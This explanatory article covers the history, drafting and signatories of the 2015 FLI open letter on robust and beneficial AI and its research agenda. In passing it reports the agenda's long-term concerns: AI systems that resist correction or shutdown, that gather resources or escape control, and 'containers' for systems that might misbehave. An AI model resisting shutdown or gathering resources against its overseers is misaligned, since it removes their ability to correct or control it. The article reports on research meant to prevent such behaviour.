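# The 2015 Open Letter on Robust and Beneficial AI and Its Research Priorities

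## What were the letter and the agenda, and how did they come about?

The 2015 open letter on artificial intelligence is a four-paragraph appeal for research that would make AI systems "robust and beneficial". The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit then less than eight months old, released it on 11 January 2015 as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). FLI attached a twelve-page agenda in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark gave examples of what to study, from unemployment and the legal liability of carmakers to keeping control of machines more capable than people. The two texts share a main title, but only the letter has the subtitle "An Open Letter".

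### FLI and the alarm of 2014

Five people founded FLI: Tegmark, an MIT professor who became its president; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Meia Chita-Tegmark of Boston University. Volunteers ran the institute, according to *Artificial intelligence research call*, a notice from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that opposes autonomous weapons. FLI aimed to reduce existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

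AI was at first only one of FLI's subjects. At the launch on 24 May 2014, in an MIT lecture hall, the actor Alan Alda moderated a discussion. According to *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014), it covered synthetic biology, genetics, automation, autonomous weapons and the long-term future of AI.

Several well-known people spoke of AI as a danger in 2014. In May, the physicist Stephen Hawking, who sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, published *Stephen Hawking* in The Independent with Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. In October, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that AI could be humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Kedmey 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*).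 The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether people could survive an intelligence explosion by setting the starting conditions of an advanced AI.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. One way it might arise is through an intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. If people built a machine better than they are at designing machines, it could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and ability would climb with little further human effort. Whether the climb would be fast, or would happen at all, depends on whether each gain in ability is large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement.

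### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

AI researchers had considered the same questions six years before the letter and had come away much less worried. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members. Their tasks included responding to the fear that people might lose control of computer-based intelligences. Nineteen of them met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009.

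They chose Asilomar partly as a symbol, because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. But Horvitz and Selman (2009) limited the comparison in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The biologists had faced a sudden new power to alter genes and had recently paused their experiments. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful" progress, and its scientists openly expressed disappointment with the pace.

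The panel worked in three groups. One discussed shorter-term issues such as privacy, the criminal use of AI and machines that can explain their reasoning. Another discussed law and ethics, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly and unforeseen mistake. The third considered the pace of AI and the loss of control, which is where Good's idea came up. Panelists were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, of a coming "singularity" (futurists' term for a moment when machine intelligence transforms the world) and of any large-scale loss of control. They suggested that scientists tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were. But they thought more research was worth doing on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

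Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quote part of this passage in the agenda. They keep the scepticism about an intelligence explosion and the call for research, but replace the words about the singularity and the large-scale loss of control with an ellipsis. The quotation also leaves out the advice to reassure the public. Readers who know the panel only through the agenda will therefore think it less dismissive than it was.

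The co-chairs' own views had shifted by 2015. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the origins of Stanford University's new long-running study of AI to the panel, and the study's topics included "Loss of Control of AI systems". In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk at FLI's January 2015 conference, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. Planning and reasoning programs had long relied on people for a description of the world, but could now get one from a camera or a microphone. He added that researchers still had no consensus on what to do.

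### The San Juan conference

About 80 people attended the conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The eleven-member scientific committee included Horvitz, Selman, Russell and Tegmark, along with the three founders of the AI company DeepMind and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research group he had co-founded, helped fund and organise the conference. The organisers admitted no journalists and forbade participants to pass on anyone's remarks without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

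After an opening morning of review talks, the programme had four sessions, on the economic impact of AI, how and when people might create human-level AI, the intelligence explosion ("science or fiction?"), and law and ethics. Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, alongside Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn. The economics and law sessions closely match the first two headings of the agenda. The organisers also used the same quip in both the programme and the agenda, that if self-driving cars halved road deaths, the makers would get lawsuits (16,000 in the programme, 20,000 in the agenda) and no thank-you notes. No session dealt mainly with the proofs, specifications and computer security that fill much of the agenda, so the drafters probably brought that part from their own field.

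The agenda already existed, at least in pieces, before the San Juan conference, and the participants improved it there, although Conn (2015), in *2015*, FLI's review of its year, calls it the key product of the conference. In a footnote to *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) say they wrote the first draft with major input from János Krámar and Richard Mallah, and they thank Horvitz, Selman, the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and many others for comments. One entry in its reference list has an access date of 27 November 2014, so some of the work was under way five weeks before anyone reached San Juan.

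Conn also writes that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference and that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end. The first claim comes from the organisation that ran the event, and the earlier AAAI panel is another reason to discount it somewhat.

### The letter's four paragraphs

The opening paragraph gives a short history of AI research. The signatories say that for about twenty years, researchers have concentrated on building intelligent agents, "systems that perceive and act in some environment". Chess programs and self-driving cars are both agents in this sense, because they take in information and do something that changes what happens next. The signatories use "intelligence" to mean the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences, a definition that doesn't require consciousness or a human-like mind. The paragraph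 ends with recent successes, including speech recognition, image classification and machine translation.

Behind this definition lies the economists' idea of rational choice, in which a utility function gives each outcome a number and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible. Since outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights each number by its probability. In symbols, it picks the action *a* with the largest value of

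Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* if the agent does *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of *o*.

Suppose a car must choose a route, and its designers have valued arriving on time at 10, slightly late at 8 and very late at 2. The motorway gives a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 10 per cent chance of arriving very late, so it scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. The back road, on which the car is sure to arrive slightly late, scores 8, so the car takes the motorway. The calculation leaves out the children playing near the back road, and anything else to which the designers did not assign a value. Real systems need not contain an explicit utility function like this one, but much of the agenda's long-term half concerns what happens when a very capable agent pursues a goal that leaves out something people care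 about.

In the second paragraph, the signatories write that once a technology has commercial value, small improvements are worth large sums, which attracts more research. They expect AI's effect on society to grow and think the end of disease and poverty "not unfathomable". They mention the risks only after this, as "potential pitfalls" for researchers to avoid.

In the third paragraph, the signatories recommend more research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial, adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They observe that AI research has mostly produced techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose" and cite the AAAI panel as an earlier attempt to look beyond such techniques. They refer readers to the agenda for examples and note that the work will need economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists. In the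 last paragraph, a single sentence, they say that such research is important and timely and can begin at once.

The letter doesn't mention superintelligence or human extinction. Its drafters wanted signatures from people who disagreed about both. It also doesn't mention autonomous weapons, which appear only in the agenda.

### How the agenda is laid out

The agenda begins with the letter's first three paragraphs, nearly word for word. The rest falls into two halves. The first, which the drafters call "short-term", deals with systems that existed or that people expected soon, under three headings:

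- **Economy:** forecasts of which jobs machines will take over, disruption in markets such as finance and insurance, policies to soften the harm, and better measures than GDP.
- **Law and ethics:** liability for self-driving cars, trade-offs between injury and property damage, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the duties of computer scientists.
- **Computer science:** four ways in which a system can fail, each with its own kind of research.

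The second half covers systems that would learn as broadly as people do and surpass them at most cognitive tasks. It leaves out the economy and the law and repeats only the four computer-science headings, with harder problems under each.

| Heading | What it means | Near-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Proving that a self-driving car meets its formal requirements | Proving things about a system that rewrites itself |
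| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt in order to collect it again | Giving a system values that nobody can write out in full |
| Security | Preventing manipulation by unauthorised parties | Detecting intrusions and malware | "Containers" for systems that might misbehave |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" | Passing the wheel from autopilot to driver | Systems that do not resist correction or shutdown |

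"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses an intelligence explosion on the last page of its main text, under long-term control, as a possibility that deserves study, but does not predict one.

### Dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May 2014 | FLI holds its launch at MIT |
| 2–5 January 2015 | San Juan conference |
| 11 January 2015 | FLI releases the letter |
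| 15 January 2015 | FLI makes public Musk's gift of $10 million for research |
| 23 January 2015 | "Last updated" date on the agenda |
| 1 July 2015 | FLI announces $7 million in grants for 37 research teams |
| Winter 2015 | *AI Magazine*, AAAI's journal, prints the letter and a revised agenda |
| February 2016 | The revised agenda appears on the preprint server arXiv |

According to Conn, Musk announced the gift at the end of the conference. The public statement came ten days later, and Siegel (2015) reposted it in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. Musk's gift paid for most of the grants that summer, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, paid for the rest. The grants were the most direct way the letter led to research.

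The agenda is dated 23 January, twelve days after the letter, so the earliest signatories may have seen a slightly different text. The difference was probably small. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in a notice with a signature count from 18 January, described a twelve-page document with the computer-science section on page 3 and control on page 5, as in the version of 23 January. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark changed more when they revised the agenda for *AI Magazine* as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In the conclusion, they reject the charge that the agenda is "anti-AI", which they had not mentioned in January.

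Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the letter for FLI on 11 January 2015, and more than 4,000 people signed it within a week. FLI's page for the letter now gives the wrong publication date, 28 October 2015. That date most likely comes from FLI's move to a new website that month, since its page on the January conference also has an October date.

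## How was the wording chosen?

### Drafters and commenters

FLI published the letter without an author's name and asked readers to send questions to Tegmark. But Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the agenda, which opens with most of the letter's text, so they very probably wrote most of the letter too. Selman contributed to both texts, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

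All three drafters took the long-term danger seriously. Russell, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig, had put his name to the warning in The Independent eight months earlier, as had Tegmark. Dewey was a research fellow on machine superintelligence at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. János Kramár, an FLI researcher, and Richard Mallah, who worked at a software company, gave "major input" and helped organise the San Juan conference.

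The people who commented on the draft disagreed more among themselves. Russell and colleagues thank seventeen of them by name. They include Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel that doubted an intelligence explosion, but also Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that studied the dangers of superintelligent machines. The list also includes Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and founders of the AI companies DeepMind and Vicarious.

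Several of the seventeen had written on subjects in the near-term half, where the drafters cite them. The law professor Ryan Calo had proposed a Federal Robotics Commission. Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, had estimated with Carl Frey which jobs computers could take over. Heather Roff had written on responsibility for lethal robots. The drafters don't say who commented on which part, but these people probably influenced those passages a good deal.

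The drafters relied on MIRI for much of the long-term half. Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as its director in 2015, reports in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) that his colleagues wrote a series of overview papers to prepare for the conference, and that the agenda cites MIRI's work extensively. At least six of the 85 numbered references in the revised agenda are MIRI technical reports from 2014, and the long-term half cites all six.

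FLI then took the letter to San Juan. A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) lists it among that year's activities as a letter "circulated at the conference". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, reported over 70 signatories, about as many people as attended the conference. The two groups were not identical, since Hawking signed but does not appear in the conference photograph. Still, the number is consistent with Conn's recollection that nearly everyone there signed before leaving.

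Nobody outside the conference knows who proposed or struck out a particular phrase. The confidentiality rule covered the discussions, and in January the organisers would not even give Popular Science a complete list of attendees, although FLI published one later. The evidence for why the wording was chosen therefore comes from comparing the texts and from what the organisers and participants said afterwards.

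### What the organisers wanted

Dina Bass and Jack Clark reported for Bloomberg, in *Is Elon Musk Right About AI? Researchers Don't Think So* (February 2015), that Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between two groups of signatories. Some thought superintelligent AI was a serious threat to humanity's existence. Others, such as Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, felt that one-sided press coverage had "impugned" their field. In *Life 3.0* (2017), his book on the future of AI, Tegmark similarly writes that he hoped the conference would lead people to stop arguing over how worried to be and agree on research that could start right away. The letter's last sentence, with its "concrete research directions that can be pursued today", fits that hope closely.

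After an email exchange with Tegmark, Emily Chung of the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported on 13 January that FLI had directed the letter to the broader AI research community. This audience explains why the letter opens with a paragraph on statistical learning and control theory, which would not suit an appeal to the public. Selman told Chung that the purpose was to get researchers and developers to pay more attention to safety. The letter was also meant to inform politicians and the public without alarming them.

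Selman's emphasis was different when he spoke to Popular Science that same week. He said the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and to raise near-term problems, such as a mortgage lender's software breaking the law by digging too far into an applicant's data. Superintelligence was "one angle that you could worry about", he said, "but it's not that big of a worry for us." Viktoriya Krakovna of FLI told the magazine that the organisers had wanted to show AI researchers as "a community of responsible people".

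Soares, by contrast, writes that he arrived expecting to argue that superintelligent machines were dangerous, but met a "rapidly-formed consensus" that many challenges lay ahead, which led to the letter. In his account, AI researchers were turning towards the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want.

Selman and Soares both attended the conference and signed the letter, but Selman's interviewer and Soares himself each had a reason to stress one side. The Popular Science article attacked frightening headlines, and its author would have welcomed the calmest quotations. The author later added a note admitting that he had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence, after Musk gave $10 million and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. Soares was writing on the eve of a MIRI fundraising drive. The two men may also have disagreed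 less than these accounts suggest, because by July 2015 Selman was an official research adviser to MIRI. Still, they could describe the same four paragraphs in opposite ways without misquoting them, which is roughly what Tegmark had been trying to achieve.

The signatories' common ground did not extend to superintelligence. Etzioni later published a survey of AI researchers and argued that it refuted Bostrom's evidence on when human-level AI might arrive. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not addressed why Bostrom's book was influential. Russell and Etzioni, the letter's first and fifteenth signatories, were still arguing in public over a question that its wording had let them avoid.

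### What the letter leaves out

A reused passage is the clearest sign that the drafters toned the letter down on purpose. In The Independent in May 2014, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek had written that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, and that nobody can predict what people might achieve with AI to magnify it. They mentioned an end to war, disease and poverty, then warned that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history. The letter repeats the passage almost word for word, but it drops war from the list and replaces the warning with a recommendation to research how to reap AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

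The most negative word in the letter is "pitfalls", which appears once. The words "risk", "danger", "threat", "harm" and "safety" do not appear. The letter also does not mention superintelligence, extinction, weapons or unemployment, although unemployment comes first in the agenda. It recommends only research and does not call for regulation. Musk, who signed it, had said at MIT in October 2014 that he was inclined to think AI needed some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level (quoted by the University of Georgia's AI Institute, 2015).

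The signatories claim a "broad consensus" only that AI research "is progressing steadily" and will probably affect society more over time. People who expected human-level AI in fifteen years and people who expected it in two hundred could both accept "steadily". The recommendation is just as easy to accept. The signatories want researchers to work "not only on making AI more capable, but also" on its benefits to society, so a company could sign without slowing any of its work or moving money between projects.

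The letter's most important clause is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." To an engineer like Selman, it is a sensible demand on ordinary software. He told Popular Science that people often give these systems fairly high-level goals, and that researchers should make sure the systems don't reach them in some dramatically unexpected way. The agenda's dirt-dumping robot vacuum cleaner is a small example. To Bostrom or Soares, the clause describes the central difficulty with a superintelligence, which might do exactly what its designers specified and so cause something nobody wanted. The phrase "increasingly capable AI systems" in the same sentence is similarly broad, covering both next year's car and a machine so capable that people would never need to build another.

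The clause leaves open who "we" are, although a carmaker, a passenger and a pedestrian may want different things from the same car. It also leaves open whether a system should do what people ask for or what they would approve of on reflection. These are hard questions, and trying to settle them in the letter would probably have meant fewer signatures.

The letter's wording is also softer than the agenda's. In the agenda, Russell and colleagues explain "robust" as meaning that "the benefits are guaranteed". In the letter they leave the word undefined and drop the guarantee. People who work on mathematical proofs of software hope for guarantees, but in 2015 few people who trained neural networks could have promised one. We can only guess why the drafters made this change, but it let people sign without believing that anyone would ever prove an AI system beneficial.

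### The insurance argument

In the agenda, the drafters could not avoid superintelligence, so they needed an argument for studying it that a sceptic could accept. They begin the long-term half with a conditional claim that extra research now is worthwhile if there is a "non-negligible probability" that researchers will, in the foreseeable future, build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They add that few people would claim with great confidence that the probability is negligible, given the poor record of such claims. The probability need not be high to justify a "modest investment", just as homeowners buy insurance without expecting a fire.

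Invented numbers help to show how far the comparison holds. Suppose a $300,000 house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is $300. An owner who pays $400 for full cover loses money on average but is still being sensible, because the fire would be ruinous and the premium is not. For research there is one more unknown, and the money is well spent, on average, if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

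Here *p* is the chance that such systems arrive, *L* is the loss if they turn out badly, *C* is the cost of the research, and *r* is how much research done now lowers the chance that they turn out badly. If *C* is $10 million, the size of Musk's gift, *p* is 10 per cent and *L* is $10 trillion, then the research pays for itself when *r* is above 1 in 100,000. If *p* is only 1 per cent, *r* must be above 1 in 10,000, which is still a very small effect.

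The drafters were therefore right that doubts about whether superintelligence will arrive are a weak objection to a small budget. The weak point in the argument is *r*. For insurance, *r* is in effect 1, because an insurer that owes $300,000 pays it when the house burns down. Nobody in 2015 knew the value of *r* for research on machines that did not exist, and if it is zero, the research is useless however large *p* and *L* are.

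Critics of Bostrom's book made both objections. Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) quotes Edward Geist calling the book "a solution that will not work to a problem that probably does not exist". The insurance argument addresses only the second half of that criticism, since a problem that probably does not exist may still be worth insuring against. To assess the first half, a reader has to go through the research questions and judge whether anyone could make progress on them, as the drafters believed. The drafters call work on systems that do not resist shutdown "tractable and useful", for example, but mostly they list topics and leave the reader to decide. Geist agreed that the time had come to take the ethics and policy of AI seriously, so he could have signed the letter without contradicting himself.

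The insurance comparison also doesn't explain why the work should start now. Homeowners have to buy insurance before a fire, but a sceptic could accept the whole argument and still prefer to wait until researchers know what kind of machine they are dealing with. Three weeks after the letter, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the director of CSER, addressed this in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He wrote that, according to most experts, human-level AI was at least decades away, and possibly centuries. He thought people would need that time, because the technical and social problems would become harder the longer they waited. This is a better reason for starting early than the insurance comparison, but the drafters do not state it explicitly.

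The same arithmetic can justify almost any expense if *L* is large enough, so a sceptic might fear that a tiny chance of an enormous loss would be used to argue for a huge budget. The drafters guarded against this with the words "modest" and "non-negligible", although they put a number on neither. Their restraint seems to have persuaded Selman. He told Popular Science that defining the superintelligence problem was a job for "a few people", and compared it to physicists calculating the effects of a cosmic cataclysm.

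### Rutherford and the astronomer

The drafters give two examples of confident dismissals that proved wrong. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". In 1956 the Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge".

Rutherford is the better example because the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the day after Rutherford's speech. The drafters left this out in January and added it for *AI Magazine*, where Russell and colleagues write that Rutherford spoke less than 24 hours before Szilard's "invention" of the chain reaction. "Invention" is a little generous, since Szilard had an idea and nobody made it work until 1942. Woolley's example is weaker because they describe him as dismissing interplanetary travel, and no person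 has yet travelled to another planet. According to the newspaper headline in their reference list, he dismissed space travel, and Sputnik proved that wrong within two years.

Two famous mistakes cannot show how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible, because the drafters picked them for being mistakes. Optimists about AI also have a bad record. Popular Science pointed out in 2015 that people had always predicted the field's most promising goals were ten or twenty years away. None of this weakens the drafters' argument much. They argued only that nobody could rule out superintelligence, not that it was likely, and errors in both directions support that.

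In the same interview, Selman said it was unclear whether computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, and that the barriers might be fundamental. Computers have since become both. Selman had left that possibility open, as the drafters asked people to do.

### Borrowed words

The starkest sentence in the agenda, near the end of the long-term half, is quoted from the framing paper that Horvitz, a former AAAI president, wrote for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study. It describes the concern that "we could one day lose control of AI systems via the rise of superintelligences" which would threaten humanity. Horvitz was reporting other people's concern, not making a prediction, and he went on to ask whether such "dystopic outcomes" were possible and what research might help.

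The drafters are similarly careful elsewhere in the long-term half. They use "It has been argued that" to introduce the claims that very capable systems will tend to be hard to control and will tend to gather resources, and then cite Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. But they assert directly that errors in specifications are "ubiquitous" in software. Academics often write like this, so the pattern alone proves little. It does fit Tegmark's stated aim, because a sceptic could more easily endorse a document that reported these arguments than one that made them.

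The drafters also borrowed from Etzioni, who thought the fear of superintelligence was exaggerated. He is not among the seventeen named commenters, but they support the case for safety research partly by quoting a 1994 paper in which he and Daniel Weld argued that society would "reject autonomous agents" without some credible means of making them safe. Weld also signed the letter.

### What changed by the winter

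By the time the agenda appeared in *AI Magazine*, at the end of 2015, the drafters had rewritten its conclusion and changed a number of details. Most of the text stayed as it was. These are the changes that alter the meaning:

| Subject | January 2015 | *AI Magazine*, Winter 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing words | AI should remain robust and beneficial, "and aligned with human interests" | Researchers have a duty to ensure that AI's impact is beneficial |
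| Responsibility for autonomous weapons | How can it "be distributed"? | How can it stay with "specific human actors"? |
| Users of autonomous weapons | No question | Would oppressors or terrorists favour them? |
| Writing the law into a machine | Hard, because people apply the law flexibly | Also hard because those people share background values that machines may lack |
| Learning what someone wants | Assume that the person is a reinforcement learner, which acts to maximise a reward | Assume that the person is "rational or nearly rational", and watch what they do |
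| Policy | Which policies are worth studying? | Also, how might governments enact them? |

The phrase "aligned with human interests" disappeared when the drafters replaced the whole final sentence to make room for a reply to the charge that the agenda was "anti-AI". The phrase closely resembles the title of a MIRI report in the reference list, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, but it is unlikely that the drafters were distancing themselves from MIRI. They kept their citations of MIRI and their discussion of aligning the values of powerful systems with human values.

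The changes on weapons probably mean more. In January, the drafters asked how responsibility for an autonomous weapon should be shared, which left the answer open. By the winter, they were asking how to keep responsibility with particular people, and they had added a question about terrorists that has an obvious answer. In July, FLI had published a separate open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which Russell helped present at a conference in Buenos Aires. The drafters don't say the changes are connected to that letter, but the new wording is closer to its position.

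In *AI Magazine*, Russell and colleagues write that the open letter had collected nearly 7,000 signatures "in support of the research priorities outlined here". But those who signed in January, including more than 4,000 in the first week, had not seen the changes to the agenda's wording on weapons. Most signatories would probably not have objected to the changes, and nobody had endorsed the agenda line by line, since the letter describes it only as a set of examples.

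## Who signed, and what did they agree to?

### The count

About 70 people had signed the letter when FLI published it. CSER reported "over 70" signatories on 11 January 2015, and The Guardian reported more than 150 a day later. By 14 January there were hundreds, according to the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015), a notice about two of its professors who had signed. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* reported more than 1,000, and the total passed 4,000 within a week of publication. By 2026 FLI's counter stood at 11,251, so more than a third of the signatures came in that first week.

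The number of signatures then grew more slowly. It was nearly 7,000 when *AI Magazine* went to press at the end of the year. FLI's web page for the letter now has two totals, "over 8,000" in the text and 11,251 on the counter, probably because nobody has updated the text.

Anyone could sign, and the journalist who reported the letter for Gizmodo did so and told readers that they could too. The Future of Life Institute says that it checks the email address behind every signature it publishes, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the names. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has contacted the person directly or found a public declaration. These are its current procedures, and those it used in 2015 may have been looser.

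These checks can show that a real person signed, but not that the person knows anything about AI. According to the editor's note in *AI Magazine*, signatories described themselves as computer scientists, engineers and statisticians, but also as artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals. The total therefore mostly reflects how widely news of the letter spread. FLI's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence has 134,015 signatures, about twelve times as many, but that doesn't mean twelve times as many experts support it. The early signatures are better evidence of what experts thought.

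### The first 112 names

*AI Magazine* printed 112 early signatories. They fall into a few groups:

| Group | Some of the early signatories |
|---|---|
| Heads of AI societies | Tom Dietterich, president of AAAI; Eric Horvitz, Tom Mitchell and Alan Mackworth, former presidents; Francesca Rossi, president of IJCAI, which runs a leading international AI conference |
| Authors of the standard textbook | Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig |
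| Leaders in deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever |
| Founders of DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman |
| Safety researchers | Nick Bostrom; Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI; Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley |
| Law and economics | Ryan Calo; Erik Brynjolfsson, who studied the digital economy at MIT |
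| Public figures | Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak |

FLI, which organised the letter, very probably arranged the signatories by standing in the field, although the editor wrote that the names appear in the order in which people signed. Russell comes first, followed by Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman and Rossi, and then the founders of two AI companies. Musk is 37th, Hawking is 46th, and Tegmark, FLI's president, is 100th.

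That order is the best evidence of whose support the organisers valued most. FLI was new, its president was a physicist, and the people best known for warning about AI, Musk and Hawking, were not AI researchers. An AI researcher could easily have taken the letter for an attack by outsiders, but this was harder with the president of AAAI listed second. Rossi's name also helped because she co-chaired an AAAI committee on the impact of AI and ethical issues, so the field had begun to look at these questions itself. The societies did not sign as organisations, but AAAI printed the letter in its magazine within the year, which it would have been less likely to do for a petition by Musk.

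The prominence of the first signatories has also caused confusion about who wrote the letter. AAAI's online catalogue lists the first ten as the letter's authors, so the standard citation credits Russell and colleagues, including Dietterich, Rossi and all three founders of DeepMind. It omits Tegmark and Dewey, who very probably wrote much of the letter.

Fifteen of the 112 worked for Google or for DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier. Twelve worked at MIRI or at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, two small organisations, so researchers who worried about superintelligence were heavily overrepresented. The signatories wrote that the research would need law as well as computer science, but only Calo's entry lists a post in law.

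Not all of the 112 early signatories had been in San Juan. The Future of Life Institute's conference booklet, *The Future of AI* (2015), contains short biographies of 75 participants, and 63 of them are among the 112. The other twelve may appear further down the full list, so this fits Conn's recollection that nearly everyone there signed. But 49 early signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Norvig and Etzioni, have no biography in the booklet. If the booklet is complete, most of the best-known people in deep learning, though not Sutskever, supported the letter without having heard the discussions that led up to it.

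### How far apart they were

Vernor Vinge, a retired computer scientist and science fiction writer, had argued in a 1993 essay that "the human era will be ended" once superhuman AI arrives. Etzioni had published an article in December 2014 titled, according to its web address, "AI won't exterminate us, it will empower us". Both were on FLI's list a month later.

Selman's doubts came from his own research on reasoning and search. He told Popular Science that people with 20 or 30 years in AI understood the problem of complexity and scaling a little better than newcomers did. He meant that a machine may be able to do something in principle and still never do it, because the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a program has to check every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the number of combinations, so a computer 1,000 times faster can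 handle only about ten more choices. Someone who has spent a career on problems like this will not expect more computing power to produce a sudden leap in intelligence.

Selman did expect AI to reach human level in 10 or 20 years at particular skills, such as recognising speech. His doubts that it would match great programmers and mathematicians have not held up. By late 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, and AI had helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. His arithmetic about the number of combinations was right, but AI systems got past that barrier mostly by learning which few were worth trying. In 2015 it was reasonable to doubt that they could learn this well enough.

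Etzioni's disagreement with Russell became public in the autumn of 2016. Etzioni had asked fellows of AAAI, an honour for senior researchers, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results. He received 80 answers, a response rate of 41 per cent:

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
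| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. In their MIT Technology Review reply, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that he had not asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had asked about this in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so Etzioni's reasoning would wrongly count him as unworried about superintelligence. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could as easily have written the headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

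Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, because people can expect something to take decades and still think it dangerous. Etzioni's figures do support the narrower claim that hardly any senior researchers thought the problem urgent. They also show that 20 of the 80 rejected the agenda's premise that such systems were a real possibility, and Dafoe and Russell said little about those 20.

Etzioni's response was friendly. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences. Inverse quotes him as saying that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but that it was not urgent.

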